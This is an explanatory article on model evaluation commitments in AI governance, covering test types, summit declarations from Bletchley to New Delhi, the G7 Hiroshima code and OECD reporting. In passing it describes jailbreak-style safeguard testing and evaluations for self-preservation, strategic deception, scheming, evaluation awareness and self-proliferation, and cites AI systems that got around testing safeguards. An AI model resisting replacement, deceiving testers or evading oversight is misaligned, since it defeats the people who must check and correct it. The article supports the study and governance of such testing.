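# Model evaluation commitments in international and national AI governance

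## What a model evaluation is and what an evaluation commitment contains

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do. An evaluation commitment is a promise or legal duty to run such a test, let someone else run it, act on the results, or disclose them. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have made many of these commitments in summit declarations, codes of practice, company policies, agreements and statutes. Most concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

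The worry behind model evaluations is that the same abilities are often both useful and dangerous. A model that writes good software can also help to write malware, and one that troubleshoots a laboratory protocol for a student may do the same for somebody building a weapon. Nobody can yet determine these abilities from a model's design. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies, new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. Companies and governments therefore test models and base release decisions partly on the results.

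People in the field don't agree on how much the word "evaluation" covers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) describes a narrow usage, limited to tests of the model and its outputs, and a broad one that also includes effects on users and society. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that inside AI companies, "evals" most often means benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score. A company and a government may therefore have quite different amounts of work in mind when the company promises "evaluation".

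### Kinds of test

Capability evaluations measure the most a model can do in a given domain. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, describes a format it often uses to evaluate hacking. Testers hide a "flag" in a target computer system, give the model some software tools, and see whether it can find the flag. A program can score each attempt, so testers can run many of them.

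How well a model performs in an evaluation depends on how hard the testers try to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. A model that fails when given a bare question may succeed with better instructions, extra training on similar tasks, or software that lets it use files and query itself repeatedly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, an industry document, places capability tests after the model has learned to follow instructions and before the developer adds guardrails, because the model typically performs best then. Guardrails can make a model refuse tasks it is able to do, which would interfere with measuring its ability.

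Safeguard evaluations measure how well a model's protections prevent misuse, and are run after those protections are added. If a model refuses to help design a new pathogen, for example, testers might rephrase the request, break it into innocent-looking steps, or try a "jailbreak", which is a prompt written to get around the restrictions. They then record how often the model complies. A model can show dangerous capabilities in a capability test and still do well on a safeguard test. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to repeat safeguard tests when they train the model further, give it a new tool or build it into a larger system.

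What a model can do and what it is inclined to do are also separate questions. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and elsewhere, pairs tests for dangerous capabilities with "alignment evaluations", which test a model's propensity to use those capabilities for harm. A tester might give a model routine office work that includes an email about plans to replace it, then watch whether it interferes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that AISI received an early snapshot of a model to test for self-preservation, among other threats, and that the testing organisation Apollo Research received one to test for strategic deception. Both also looked for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use.

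Uplift studies use human participants to measure uplift, the amount by which a model improves a person's ability to do a task compared with other available help. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, one group gets a frontier model, a control group gets only web search, and both attempt steps of a protocol for synthesising a pathogen. AISI picks tasks that are not themselves harmful but still show something about misuse. The difference between the two groups' results indicates the risk that the model adds, so the control group is essential. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that reports from other kinds of adversarial testing rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could manage with ordinary tools.

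Red-teaming is a method that can serve several of these purposes. People or programs deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm. At AISI, an expert may take a model through the steps of a particular crime to see where it helps, or may start with an open goal such as "make a lot of money" and explore how far the model gets. Unlike a benchmark, red-teamers can adapt to what the model does. But they don't randomly assign people to work with or without the model, so their work doesn't estimate how much the model would improve an ordinary user's performance.

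### The model and the product

These tests can be run on a model or a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system, or product, that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The European Commission explains that an AI agent, meaning a model set up to pursue goals with tools and little supervision, will usually count as a system under European Union law too, because it usually has an interface.

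Ordinary product testing starts from the intended use. A bank that buys a chatbot to answer questions about mortgages can check whether it does so. The definitions in the EU's AI Act, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, use the term "intended purpose" for this and apply it to systems. They define a general-purpose AI model without mentioning a purpose, as one that shows "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products.

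Testing a model for one intended use is therefore not enough. The bank's chatbot may run on the same model as a programming agent and a chemistry tutor. The bank can't infer from a perfect score on mortgages whether the model can find flaws in software, and any such ability would remain in the model behind the supplier's filter. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that customers usually use a "filtered" model, and that hundreds of applications may depend on a single model, so one fault can appear in all of them.

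Testing the model alone isn't enough either, since tools can add abilities and filters can remove them. Companies may sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models, not systems, but signatories recognise that they should consider the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs. Sometimes the problem comes from the product built on the model. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that the application's own components had drawn out the behaviour.

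### The seven parts of a commitment

An evaluation commitment, whether it is one line in a communiqué or a long code, has seven parts, though its drafters may have left several of them blank:

1. whom it binds
2. which models it covers
3. when testing happens
4. what access the tester gets
5. what standard the test must meet
6. what follows from the result
7. who learns of it

The party bound by an evaluation commitment may be the company that trained the model, a company that modified it, a company that built a product on it, or a government that has promised to do its own testing. To specify which models the commitment covers, drafters need to identify capable models before anyone has tested them, and they often rely on the computing power used in training. According to the European Commission, the AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than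 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. AISI has also used training compute as a rough guide, while acknowledging that it could miss risky systems.

An evaluation commitment can set a single date or a schedule for testing. Signatories of the European Commission's code commit to carrying out a full risk assessment at least before they place a model on the market. They also commit to running lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points they describe in advance, such as the time elapsed or the computing power used so far.

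Testers' access to a model varies in depth and duration. They may get only the chat window that any customer sees, or a version of the model without its safeguards. The AI Security Institute estimates that automated tests take a few days, tests with some manual work take one to two weeks, and full expert red-teaming, perhaps with an uplift study, takes several weeks. Granting only three days of access therefore in effect limits testers to automated tests.

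The standard is the technical part of a commitment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies as examples of state-of-the-art evaluation under the code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also requires testers to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches both what likely misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model.

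An evaluation result may lead to no action, further testing, stronger safeguards or a decision not to release the model. Many companies publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that links test results to safeguards and release decisions. These frameworks usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company has said it will add protections or stop. Under the EU code, a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable adds protections and then assesses the model again.

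Evaluation results can go to the developer's own managers, a regulator or the public. Signatories of the code report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Future of Life Institute lists one arrangement in which outside evaluators may publish their findings independently, but only after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted them.

### Declaration, pledge and law

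Documents that contain the same seven parts can differ greatly in how binding they are. A political declaration records what governments recognise or intend. At the Seoul summit of 2024, for example, 27 countries and the EU recognised that governments have a role in setting the thresholds at which AI risks become unacceptable. A government that signs such a declaration and then does nothing breaks no law and faces embarrassment at most.

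A voluntary pledge or agreement is usually more specific, because a particular organisation commits to a particular action. A frontier safety framework is a pledge to the public, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. An agreement has a named partner, such as a government institute that will receive models before release. Either can be quite demanding, but whether the company keeps it depends largely on its goodwill and concern for its reputation. The report cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

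Binding law adds an authority that can compel compliance. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, to evaluate those models. The European Commission can enforce this duty with fines from 2 August 2026.

A voluntary text can be more precise than a binding one. Article 55 of the AI Act calls for "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) notes that the Act offers little guidance on what such an evaluation should entail. The code is far more detailed, yet it is voluntary and, in the Commission's words, "does not impose obligations". Companies that sign it get a simpler way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, so in practice the code supplies much of the content of a legal duty.

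### One clause, worked through

A company could do very little testing and still keep a commitment that sounds firm, such as "developers will test their most advanced models before release." This clause is invented but fairly typical.

The clause binds "developers", which plainly includes a company that trained a model from scratch. It is much less clear whether the term covers a small firm that downloads somebody else's model, trains it further on chemistry papers and sells the result.

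"Their most advanced models" could mean the best models each company has or the best in the world. Under the first reading, a start-up must test its best model even if it is years behind the frontier, and a leading laboratory may skip its second-best model even if it is better than anything its rivals sell.

A commitment to test a model "before release" could be met by testing an unfinished version six months earlier or by testing on the day of release. "Release" is also vague, so the duty to test may not yet apply if the company's own staff use the model for six months before any customer sees it. After release, the company can connect the model to the web or to a tool that runs code without testing it again.

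The commitment doesn't mention access. The company could test its own model and give no one else access, or it could invite an independent assessor and offer only the public chat window.

The clause sets no standard for the testing, so a hundred multiple-choice questions would count as a test, as would a month of expert red-teaming on a version of the model without safeguards. It also doesn't specify which dangers to test for or whom the testers should imitate. A novice with a laptop and a well-funded team of specialists would get very different results from the same model, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that evaluators should specify which kind of actor they have in mind.

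The promise also doesn't require the company to act on the result. The company could find that its model gives a beginner real help towards making a biological weapon, release the model the next day, and still have fully kept its promise. It doesn't have to tell anyone what it found or that it ran the evaluation.

Moving the clause from a communiqué into a statute would change the consequences for a company that ran no test, but it would not close the gaps above. Closing them would take a much longer clause. It might require any company that offers a model above a stated training size to give a named institute a copy without safeguards, four weeks before anyone outside the company can use the model and again after each major change. The institute would have to test the copy for listed dangers by a published method. The company would have to hold the model back if it crossed a stated threshold,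 and the regulator would receive the full report.

There is disagreement over whether drafters should write such a detailed commitment. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that requirements for model evaluation and red-teaming should probably stay rather abstract for now. El Filali and Bedar see the sense in this because methods change fast and a detailed rule can soon be obsolete, but they note that an abstract rule leaves the developer to decide what the duty means. A detailed commitment is also risky, because a company could meet every listed requirement and miss a danger that nobody had thought to list.

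## How testing entered government declarations, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments began including clauses on testing frontier models in international texts in the autumn of 2023, most of them about as loose as the invented one above. By then, researchers had published a case for such tests, and several companies had promised to run them.

### The case for testing in 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023, made the fullest version of the argument. It defined "extreme" as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Regulators at the time mostly classified AI by its use, as the draft EU AI Act did by listing "high-risk" applications. The paper argued that they should also examine the model itself, because a model's dangerous abilities carry over into every product built on it. It noted that safety rules for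 food, drugs, cars and airliners already depend on tools for assessing new products.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks", a 2023 paper, listed nine dangerous abilities, including hacking, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation (a model's ability to escape its developer's control and keep copies of itself running). It proposed a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it had harmful aims of its own.

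Before training a model, a developer would test smaller ones to forecast what it might do. The developer would then test the model itself at intervals during training and again before release, and would continue testing after release because users find uses that testers miss. Bad results would be grounds for pausing training or holding back release.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" recommended that policymakers track dangerous capabilities, invest in outside evaluation, require external audits of highly capable models, and write the tests into regulation so that developers could not deploy models posing extreme risks. It also warned that tests would miss some dangers and that too much faith in a good result could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

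ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Governments could therefore ask companies for testing that had some precedent.

In July 2023, the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from seven American companies, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists eight commitments, including internal and external red-teaming for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers such as biological and cyber threats. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence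 Companies* (2023) adds that independent experts would carry out part of the testing.

The pledge was headed "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public", but the sentence below the heading promised only tests. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the White House had defined the models concerned as "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The pledge therefore excluded every model on the market that July. The companies promised to publish reports on what their new models could do, but no test result obliged them to hold a model back.

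### Two texts from Bletchley Park

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries included both the United States and China, along with India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia.

The countries affirmed that developers of unusually powerful AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through safety testing and evaluations. The companies were not parties to the declaration, so this was the countries' opinion of their duties, not a promise the companies made. The countries also encouraged everyone involved to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. A company could publish a testing plan, keep every result to itself, and still have done what the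 countries encouraged.

The countries' agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies", which would include evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and more expertise inside government. Each country would make its own policy, and the countries recognised that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety.

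Nobody promised in the declaration to test a model. Of the seven parts of a commitment, it includes something about the parties and the kind of model, and a little about openness. It sets no date for testing, no right of access and no consequence for a bad result.

A smaller group went further the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, describes a meeting of leaders from ten countries and the EU with ten companies (counting Google DeepMind separately from Google). Eighteen of the countries behind the declaration, including China and India, did not take part. The wording suggests that the group was smaller partly because participants wanted to test for national security risks with governments that had "aligned interests", which would be hard to arrange with a rival.

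The statement is more definite than the declaration on several points. It calls for tests before and after deployment, covering national security, public safety and serious societal harm. Governments recognised an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models developed in their own countries. Judging by the companies that attended, the United States would do most of that work, and Britain and France would do some. The testing government would share the results with other countries where the model was going on sale, if it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

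The press took this as a firm deal. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* opened by saying that government officials would examine the companies' models under a "landmark new agreement". The statement itself uses softer verbs. Participants "recognised" and "acknowledged" some things, and governments "plan to" do others. No company committed in the statement to handing over a model by any date.

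Britain took one concrete step by launching the AI Safety Institute, which aimed to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models. But Pinsent Masons noted that the British government had also made clear that the institute would not certify any system as "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. Companies would still decide whether to release their models, whatever the tests found.

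### Seoul adds dangers and a deadline

The next summit took place in Seoul in May 2024. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects the three texts that governments agreed there. Leaders of the same ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration, which mentions the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and a set of company commitments made at the summit. In an annex, they stated their intention to develop a network for safety science, which might include creating evaluations jointly. A day later, ministers from the EU and 27 countries, including India but not China, issued a longer statement that contains most of the new material on testing.

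The ministers were more specific than anyone at Bletchley about what testers should look for. They named two kinds of severe risk: that a model might meaningfully help non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, and that it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

The language on who should do the testing got weaker between Bletchley and Seoul. Governments at Bletchley recognised a role in "seeing that" outside evaluations happen, while ministers at Seoul recognised a role in "promoting" them, and only for models that "could pose severe risks". That limit is a bit circular, since a government often can't tell which models those are until somebody has tested them.

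The ministers aimed to work out risk thresholds with companies, academics and civil society, and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. A threshold would have given test results a specific meaning, which the Bletchley texts had not done. The ministers' institutes would also share evaluation data sets and work on testing guidelines that took account of different cultures and languages.

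### Paris and New Delhi

The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 contained no thresholds. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the research centre Carnegie India, describe it as a text about sustainability, human rights and inclusion. They counted references to AI safety in each summit's main declaration and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, six at Paris and none at New Delhi. Word counts are a crude measure, but this decline matches the content of the declarations.

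Nearly 60 countries endorsed the Paris statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. British officials complained that the text didn't go far enough on national security and was unclear about global governance, while the American vice-president argued in his speech that discussion should turn to AI's opportunities and that Europe was regulating too much. The statement contained so little about testing that testing was hardly the obstacle for either country.

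Both countries came back for the New Delhi summit in February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, including China and Russia, as endorsers of the declaration, plus the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund. This makes it by far the broadest agreement of the series. The declaration does not contain the words "testing" or "evaluation". Its passage on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks.

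The item closest to testing is the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform of tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone may use and adapt. According to Singh and colleagues, a working group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of resources for testing, evaluation and deployment in the Global South. The Trusted AI Commons appears to be the same project, renamed without the word "safety".

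*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, who said people in the corridors had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever." He complained that none of this discussion reached the official outcome.

A separate document for companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, did cover evaluation. India's technology minister announced it at the opening ceremony, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). Thirteen firms signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and India's Sarvam AI. They promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultural settings.

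This promise addresses a different problem from the one that worried people at Bletchley. It mainly concerns whether a model works properly for a Tagalog speaker, and a company could do excellent work on that without learning whether the model can help make a weapon.

Many languages with millions of speakers still appear in only one benchmark, according to Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*. Translating an English test is a poor fix. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries, so a health test written for Western users and translated into an Indian language may leave out the symptoms that Indian users want to know about. Bhatia and colleagues want local experts to help design and run the tests, outsiders to be able to run their own, and companies to publish results regularly. Otherwise, they warn,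 the commitment to multilingual testing could become "a mere box-checking exercise".

### Two calls in the autumn of 2026

Testing for dangerous abilities returned to the diplomatic agenda within months. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders backed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and the European Commission. They cited recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems.

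The leaders want mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model crosses a defined threshold. The call has no legal force, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

France led its own effort seven weeks later, the "Paris call for AI safety and security" of 9 November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names Canada, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain among the governments that joined, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere among the companies. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not join.

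Evaluations under the Paris call should cover both malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the Ottawa law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau had no objection to the contents of the declaration Canada joined, but he said that nobody would follow up and that voluntary industry standards had already failed.

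The United States and China were meanwhile discussing AI testing. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the two sides would use talks in Shenzhen to work out how to share ways of testing advanced AI and how to warn each other of safety problems.

The table below compares the texts that contain a commitment or demand about testing. It omits the Paris statement of 2025 and the New Delhi Declaration, which contain neither. A dash marks a part that the text does not specify.

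| Text | Whom it binds | Models | When | Access | Standard | What follows | Who learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023 | 15 companies, voluntarily | More powerful than the frontier at signing | Before release | Some outside experts; depth open | Red-teaming in listed risk areas | — | The public, through company reports |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, politically | Frontier AI | — | — | Metrics and tools to come | — | Developers should be open about plans |
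| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | Ten countries, the EU and ten companies, politically | Next-generation frontier models | Before and after deployment | Outside evaluators; depth open | Three risk areas; shared standards to come | — | Other governments, where sharing is safe |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, politically | Frontier models that could pose severe risks | — | Outside evaluators; depth open | Named dangers; guidelines to come | Thresholds to come | — |
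| New Delhi company commitments, 2026 | 13 companies, voluntarily | The companies' own systems | — | — | Under-represented languages and cultures; no common method | — | — |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Nobody yet; 22 leaders ask companies and governments to act | The most advanced models | Before deployment | Enough for independent evaluators to judge risks | Common standards to come | Governments might meet when a model crosses a threshold | Governments, through incident reports |
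| Paris call, November 2026 | The governments and companies that signed, voluntarily | Frontier models | — | Some independent testing | Must cover misuse and loss of control | Shutdown when things go wrong, with no link to a test score | The public, through a directory |

### Evidence or delay?

Testing probably appealed to so many governments because it produces evidence, which they badly needed in 2023, and because promising to test let them put off an argument about rules.

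Governments did need evidence. The countries at Bletchley stated that the capabilities behind the risks "are not fully understood", and the companies knew far more about their models than any ministry did. Britain then spent money on studying those capabilities, which it would not have needed to do just to appear active. The dangers that ministers named at Seoul are also the kind one would list for testers.

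But if governments had mainly wanted evidence, they would presumably have decided who receives it and what the recipients do with it. The "what follows" column is nearly empty. Only the Bletchley testing statement provides for governments to share results with each other, and that promise is heavily qualified. A public directory of results had to wait until November 2026, and it is still only a plan.

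Delay explains those blanks better. In May 2023, researchers made four suggestions to policymakers. The governments at Bletchley took up the two that require no rules, tracking capabilities and investing in evaluation, but not compulsory audits or limits on deployment. The Seoul ministers later promised thresholds, which are closer to a rule, but the Paris summit passed without them. The American position fits too, since a government can evidently talk about testing while refusing common rules. Nolan reports that at New Delhi the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised oversight of AI, yet nine months later Bessent was preparing to discuss test methods with China.

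Delay can't be the full explanation, though. Disagreement over AI was worse in 2025 and 2026 than at Bletchley, so a phrase that hides disagreement should have been even more useful. Instead, the drafters at Paris and New Delhi largely dropped testing and agreed on access and development.

Not all of the delay was evasion. In 2023 the researchers themselves described outside evaluation as under-developed, and a binding rule written that autumn would have relied on tests that barely existed. That justification has since weakened. The 22 leaders who signed the September 2026 call want tests and rules together, but they left governments to negotiate the thresholds for action.

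## The Hiroshima code of conduct and its reporting framework

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies whose meetings the EU also attends, launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. Just before the Bletchley summit, the G7 issued the two main texts, a set of eleven guiding principles for AI developers and a code of conduct with eleven actions that gives them more detailed guidance. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology kept by an advocacy group, dates both texts to 30 October 2023. In December, G7 ministers combined the code with a version of the principles meant for everyone who builds or uses AI, and called the result a "Comprehensive Policy Framework".

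The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* applies to organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", including generative AI and foundation models (large models that other products can be built on). The G7 set no threshold of size or computing power, so each organisation decides whether its systems are advanced enough. Companies, universities, charities and public bodies may all endorse the code, but the text contains no procedure for doing so and no list of endorsers.

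The G7 describes the code as voluntary guidance for use while governments work on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. Four of its eleven actions deal mainly with testing and its results. The other seven concern governance policies, security, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, global problems such as climate change, technical standards, and data protection.

### What developers "should" do

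Action 1 covers testing before and during deployment. Developers are to take "appropriate measures" to identify, evaluate and reduce risks, including both internal tests and "independent external testing measures". Red-teaming is only an example of a suitable method. Testing "should" take place in secure environments and at several checkpoints, particularly before release.

The G7 was quite specific about dangers. It listed seven kinds of risk:

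- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking
- harm to health and safety, including through control of physical systems
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city or field of activity

The verb also changes here, from "should" to "commit", but organisations commit only to "devote attention" to these risks "as appropriate". A developer could arguably keep this commitment by holding a meeting about biological weapons and deciding that no test was needed.

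Under Action 2, developers "should" watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and take "appropriate action". The G7 only encourages them to consider bounties for outsiders who find faults.

Under action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every "significant" new release, but the G7 did not define "significant". The report should include, "for example", details of safety evaluations, the model's abilities and limitations, its effects on society, and the results of red-teaming. Because these are only examples, a developer could leave out the red-teaming results and still follow the code. Under action 4, organisations should also share evaluation reports "as appropriate" with other developers, researchers and public authorities.

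The code mostly uses "may" to give governments latitude. Countries "may take their own unique approaches" to implementing it, and the G7 "may explore" developing ways to monitor whether organisations follow it.

The code does not tie any test result to a particular response. The closest it comes to a stopping rule is a statement in the preamble that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". If testing showed that a model helped beginners make a pathogen, its developer would have to decide alone whether the risk was substantial.

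### From the code to a questionnaire

In March 2024, G7 ministers planned tools to monitor how organisations apply the code. They wanted to foster accountability and understand the code's "impact and effectiveness", according to *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, an annex to their Trento declaration. The ministers gave the work to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that collects data and drafts common standards.

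The OECD tested a draft questionnaire from July to September 2024 with 20 organisations in 10 countries. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the organisations included AI developers, start-ups, research institutions and firms that sell compliance and auditing services. None came from Italy, which held the G7 presidency that year. Participants generally liked the code, but Digital Policy Alert's *OECD members*, a summary of the pilot's findings, records complaints about repetitive questions and unexplained terms. Some participants also worried about what would happen to confidential information.

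The finished version opened in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. Its questions about evaluation, in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, ask an organisation:

- how it identifies and evaluates risks throughout a system's life
- how it tests whether a model is fit to move beyond development
- whether it uses risk metrics, and with what caveats
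- whether it draws on independent outside experts
- how tests inform its response to the risks it finds
- whether and how it tests in secure environments
- what evaluation details and results it publishes, and how it shares them with others

An organisation can answer all of these questions without disclosing any test results. The questions cover bias and privacy but not weapons, offensive hacking or models that copy themselves, which are the most alarming items on the G7's list. A developer that had never tested for any of those three could complete the form truthfully without revealing that.

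An organisation files a report by completing the form online and confirming that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name and does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them first. Participants receive recognition under a "HAIP Brand" (for Hiroshima AI Process), but the OECD warns that this recognition does not endorse their practices or certify that they comply with the code.

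The OECD summarises the submissions and counts the practices they describe. In September 2025 it published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the first 20 submissions. More recent posts by its staff cover 31 reports filed between June and September 2026. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. These figures are based on the organisations' own accounts, so they can't establish how well anyone carries out the assessments.

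### The 2026 revision and who reports

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026. Model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use) can now concentrate on the questions that fit their role. The new version also adds questions about agents. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, several questions combine tick-boxes with free text, so that readers can see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out.

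The OECD's public list contained 60 reports at the end of November 2026, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. The number of organisations is smaller because many have filed twice. Those that reported in 2026 include Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, as well as RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and a preparatory school in South Korea. The code was written for developers of the most advanced AI, but anyone who works with such systems can report, and the OECD designed the revision to attract smaller firms.

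At the launch of version 2.0, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had promised to complete the new form. Fewer than half had done so by the end of November, and Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral were among those that had not. The OECD had asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but it will now include any that arrive by 15 January 2027. Meta, xAI and Chinese developers do not appear on the list for either year.

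Governments have joined in greater numbers, with 66 countries and regions in the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group by March 2026. Japan started the group for governments that support the process. But membership doesn't automatically let a country's companies take part. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) counted 13 member countries whose organisations could not report under the first version of the framework, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study for the Brookings Institution. Eligibility depended on a country's ties to the OECD's work on AI.

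### Two submissions from April 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic both filed their first reports on the evening of 15 April 2025. The questions were the same, but OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) consists mostly of prose, while Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mostly refers readers to the Transparency Hub on the company's website.

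| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How do you test a model's fitness to leave development? | Red-teaming by people and by programs, with GPT-4o as an example | See the Transparency Hub |
| Do you use risk metrics? | Yes, such as how often outputs are flagged; no values given | See the Transparency Hub |
| Do you use outside experts? | Yes, including the American and British institutes, METR and Apollo Research | See the Transparency Hub |
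| How do tests inform action? | They can lead to retraining, new safeguards or limits on release; no case given | See the Transparency Hub |

OpenAI's answer about GPT-4o is the most concrete of these. More than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested versions of the model for several months before release. This is useful information about effort, but it doesn't include what the red-teamers found, how often they got past the safeguards, or what OpenAI changed as a result.

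For more detail, OpenAI refers readers to its system cards, which report tests of particular models. The submission mentions that Apollo tested the o1 model for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) and that METR tested its ability to act autonomously and do AI research. It omits the findings, which are in o1's system card.

Finding Anthropic's evaluation details takes more steps. The document version of its Transparency Hub explains that the company evaluates models at set intervals for warning signs of catastrophic risk, works out possible threats with outside experts, and uses red-teaming. It presents these as techniques that Anthropic "may employ", so it describes the company's methods only in general terms. Test results for an actual model are in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to which the Hub linked. Anthropic stated in its submission that its public documentation contained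 everything on the questionnaire's list, including evaluation details and red-teaming results. If so, Anthropic was disclosing the information, but the G7 report was a poor place to look for it.

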